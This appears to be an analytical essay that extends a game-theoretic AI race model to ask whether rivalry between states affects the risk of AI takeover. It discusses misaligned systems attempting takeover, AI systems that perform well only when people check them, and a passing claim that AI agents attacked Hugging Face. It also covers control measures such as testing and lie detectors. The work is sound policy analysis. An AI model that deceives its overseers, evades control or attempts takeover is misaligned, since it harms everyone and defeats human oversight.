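The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes that a fully careful team always produces a safe system. A small extension, which they do not make, is to assume that full care works only with probability q. A team with safety level s then succeeds with probability qs, so the risk of disaster is 1 − qs.

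Take two teams with μ = 1, neither of which knows anyone's capability. With e again standing for enmity, q now multiplies both the gain from cutting safety by a small amount ε and the cost of doing so:

ε × qse = qε/2, so s = 1/(2e)

The q on each side cancels. Poor prospects reduce the value of winning and the harm from carelessness in the same proportion, so the teams take the same precautions as before, with full safety at an enmity of 0.5 and half of that at an enmity of 1.

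| Chance that full care works (q) | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 | Added by rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 0.05 | 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |

Only someone nearly certain that care is useless should expect rivalry to make little difference to M. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to that view. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of their book's online supplement, calls alignment a "cursed problem" that looks very difficult because of its basic features. MIRI's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* adds that nobody is anywhere close to knowing how to grow AIs that robustly care about anything their designers want.

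The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says Yudkowsky puts the chance of takeover above 98%. If even full care left a 98% risk, q would be 2%, and doubling enmity would add one percentage point to the risk. The post considers takeover plausible but finds the argument for near-certainty weak. *Success without dignity* finds it plausible that the alignment problem for roughly human-level AI is easy or even nonexistent, but also that it is "fiendishly hard". Someone that unsure can't treat care as useless. If q is equally likely to be 0% or 90%, its average is 45%, and doubling enmity adds 22.5 percentage points to the risk.

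Yudkowsky and Soares don't think q must stay low forever, either. MIRI's page on hardware overhang says that alignment requires serial effort, so some of the work has to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are. Full care might then barely help a developer that builds next year. Waiting decades might help a great deal, but rivalry makes such a wait less likely.

This is why Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt, and why MIRI publishes a draft treaty alongside the book. Conflict may decide whether governments agree to anything like it. Suppose any system built soon would have a 95% chance of leading to a takeover. If friendly governments had a 40% chance of agreeing on a lasting ban and hostile ones had a 10% chance, the risk of takeover would be 57% and 85.5% respectively. If the system had only a 20% chance of leading to a takeover, those risks would be 12% and 18%,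 a much smaller difference. Pessimists about alignment therefore have more reason than optimists to worry about relations between governments.

Rivalry is already an argument against a ban. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States, China and other states are putting exponentially more resources into AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. A government that wants this power is unlikely to give it up while a rival might keep it. Even governments that wanted a ban might refuse the monitoring needed to verify it, which Rendall and colleagues identify as a key difficulty. Good relations wouldn't guarantee a ban, and hostile states might sabotage and delay each other's projects, but conflict changes B in both cases.

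### If alignment succeeds even when the builders rush

Some researchers think developers are already solving alignment through ordinary AI development. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that getting AI systems to do what their users intend "is basically happening", though he is not fully convinced. An earlier post, *Alignment By Default*, gave alignment about a 10% chance of happening this way.

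Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two reasons for this optimism. Language models gain an understanding of human values from the vast amount of human writing they learn from, whereas researchers once expected to have to instil it by trial and error. Progress has also come in small steps, so developers can learn from failures and try again. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

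A second extension of the 2013 model represents this view. Let h be the chance of disaster if the builders take no care at all, and let full care again guarantee safety. The risk is then h(1 − s), which cannot be higher than h. If Dalrymple's upper figure were the right value for h, rivalry could add at most 8 percentage points. (His estimate concerns extinction rather than takeover, so this is only a rough guide.)

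Eight points is enough to matter. Transformer points out that even a 5% chance of extinction could make AI the biggest threat humanity faces, exceeding some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

Teams also respond to a lower h by taking less care. With two teams and μ = 1, a small cut in safety now costs a team hε/2, while the extra wins are worth ε × e × (1 − h(1 − s)). If a team gains more than it loses at every safety level, it drops all its precautions. The equilibrium risks are:

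| Danger of taking no care (h) | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |

With h at 0.1, any enmity above about 0.056 makes both teams abandon their precautions, so mild rivalry makes them as careless as intense rivalry does. But the 10% risk still comes from rivalry, because teams that didn't care who won would remain perfectly safe.

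The table also shows that safer technology can increase the risk. For teams with an enmity of 0.5, making carelessness half as dangerous raises the risk from zero to 50%, because they stop taking precautions. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* respond to safer technology in a similar way. Real developers don't know h, and customers would still reward some precautions, so the change would probably be less abrupt.

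h may also not be low for the systems that could take over. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they, too, had presumably learned from human writing.

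Greenblatt rejects both extremes and thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce it to 7%. Rivalry would have no effect on M only if the risk were about the same with full care as with none. If the risk were 10% with full care and 60% with none, rivalry could move M anywhere between those figures.

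### If companies would rush without help from states

Commercial competition might account for all the haste in building the system, in which case hostility between states would add none. But competition between companies is also a kind of human conflict, so this premise can show at most that conflict between states is irrelevant.

MIRI's page on hardware overhang concludes that AI executives will seize on any argument that might excuse racing. It gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who argued in 2023 that advancing quickly would prevent a large stock of chips from building up before powerful AI arrived. He then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make pauses depend on its competitors is also some evidence for MIRI's conclusion. If MIRI is right, executives would find another excuse to race if peace with China removed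 this one.

But a government could make every company slow down together, and some excuses persuade governments better than others. Shulman told Patel that officials may have to choose between scientists who disagree, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about the danger, and Yann LeCun, who has generally dismissed it. A national security official who cares only about staying ahead of foreign rivals may prefer promoting LeCun's view.

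Conflict between states could therefore increase the risk without making any company more reckless. Suppose unregulated companies have a 60% chance of causing a disaster, and a law could bring this to zero. If good relations give the law a 60% chance of passing, the risk is 24%. If hostility reduces that chance to 20%, the risk is 48%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a government can pursue safety without giving up its lead. It starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If so, officials could regulate companies with little harm to national security. They might still refuse because they overestimate that harm, and rivalry makes it easier for companies to exploit the mistake. But companies would also lobby against regulation in a peaceful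 world, so it is uncertain how much of the resistance would disappear without the rivalry.

### If someone will build the systems anyway

Even without hostility, a world with many developers may build dangerous systems. Rendall and colleagues mention the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning developers disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one decides the outcome. If six developers each had an independent 15% chance of wrongly judging a system safe to build, there would be about a 62% chance that at least one would build it. Peace between governments wouldn't remove this problem, though it might help them agree on a rule that no developer may proceed alone.

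Delay may not last, either. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* argues that a world that avoids the alignment problem for now must either prevent superintelligent agents forever or face the problem later.

But "eventually" could mean next year or in thirty years. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they require. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, action by the US government one to three years, and a leading company's own head start two to nine months. If these planning assumptions are even roughly right, "at much the same time" is false in the respect that matters most for alignment. Shulman thinks governments have a real opportunity to restrict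 unsafe development beforehand because the supply chain for advanced chips is centralised.

Suppose someone will nevertheless finish in 2030, whatever governments do. B is then the same in a calm world and a rivalrous one, but M may differ. The builder could be careful or reckless, and it could spend the last six months testing the system or trying to beat a competitor. A fixed date makes conflict irrelevant only if care has no effect or is the same in both worlds.

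Someone who believes both that the system will inevitably be built and that aligning it is hopeless would conclude that human conflict doesn't matter while the system is being built either. Few people act as though they believe both. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is close to hopeless for now, but they campaign for a halt because they don't think building the system is inevitable.

### Rivalry and the speed of takeoff

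The irrelevance claim assumes a fast takeover, and conflict may help determine whether takeover is fast. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes one way it could be. If enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when somebody works out the software, one system will quickly become many. If each copy needs 1,000 chips, a world with a million suitable chips could run 1,000 copies at once, and a world that had built ten million could run 10,000.

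States that race to build data centres could therefore make takeoff more sudden, but they could also make it more gradual by making software advances come sooner. A commenter on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leans towards thinking that speeding up AI now is mildly good, because an earlier intelligence explosion would be slowed by a shortage of chips and society would start to take AI seriously sooner. The commenter admits to going back and forth on the question.

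MIRI doubts that a shortage of chips would slow things down for long. An AI that used much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and thousands of faster systems could follow. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. If training takes more computing power than running the finished system, the training hardware would also be free to run copies.

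The direction of rivalry's effect on takeoff is therefore unclear, but rivalry probably has some effect. Greenblatt's most cooperative plan includes a slow, controlled takeoff, which would hardly be possible if competing states were racing to get through it first.

This matters even if human division never helps an AI during its attempt. Suppose that B × M is 0.3 in both a calm world and a rivalrous one, and that an attempt succeeds 99% of the time after a fast takeoff and 50% of the time after a slow one, whether or not humans are united. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20% in the calm world and 50% in the rivalrous one, the risk is about 18% in the first and 22% in the second. Someone who compared the two worlds only at the same takeoff speed would find that rivalry made no difference.

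The speed of AI progress also affects how hard alignment is. Shulman worries that some safety properties may emerge only when an AI is close to human level. By then, an intelligence explosion could already be well under way, leaving researchers very little time. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on the expectation that progress will stay smooth and no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

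A fast takeoff is therefore some evidence that even careful builders would fail to align the system, which gives limited support to upstream irrelevance. It is equally strong evidence that rushed builders would fail. If rivalry made the takeoff fast, it also helped make alignment harder.

### Careless building and later defences

A developer that hurries is more likely to produce a misaligned system and less likely to have good defences against it. Shulman thinks people might get a second chance even if early systems had bad motives. While people still controlled the servers, they could make the systems help with alignment research, test them in artificial situations and try to build lie detectors from their internal workings. The systems would have to keep performing well whenever people checked them, even when someone asked for a plan to suppress a robot rebellion.

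This second chance depends on secure computers, thorough testing and enough time, and a race makes all of them scarcer. Secrecy also means fewer outsiders know the system well enough to help if something goes wrong. Some of the damage from rivalry during development may therefore show up only in T.

Suppose that careful and careless developers are equally likely to build the first takeover-capable system. A careful developer's system has a 20% chance of being misaligned and attempting takeover, and a 30% chance of succeeding if it tries. For a careless developer's system, the figures are 60% and 70%. M is then 0.4, and T is 0.6 because most of the misaligned systems come from careless developers, so the overall risk is 24%. If cooperation made every developer careful, the risk would fall to 6%. Someone who lowered M to 0.2 but left T at 0.6 would estimate 12%.

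Confidence in the defence could make developers less careful. The extension with h can represent this too, if we take h to be the chance that a careless developer's AI takes over despite everyone's resistance, and assume that a failed takeover harms nobody. At maximum enmity, a defence that cut h from 1 to 0.8 would raise the overall risk from 50% to 60%. A real failed takeover would probably ruin the developer, so the effect should be smaller and might disappear.

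None of this dependence would matter to T if an AI were strong enough to defeat any defence, however carefully its developer had prepared.

### What remains of the claim

The claim that human conflict is irrelevant only after the AI is built is right in one sense, because an AI's overwhelming strength doesn't prove that conflict played no part in building it.

Human conflict during the system's development would not matter if taking more care did nothing to prevent misalignment and somebody were bound to build the system soon anyway. But evidence for those two conditions would have to come mainly from alignment research and from politics.

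Upstream and downstream are also harder to separate than the product B × M × T suggests, because conflict during development can change how fast takeoff is and how well people can defend themselves afterwards. Peace between the rival governments would change almost nothing if it came on the day of an overwhelming attack, but peace five years earlier might change who built the system, how carefully they built it, and whether the attack was overwhelming.
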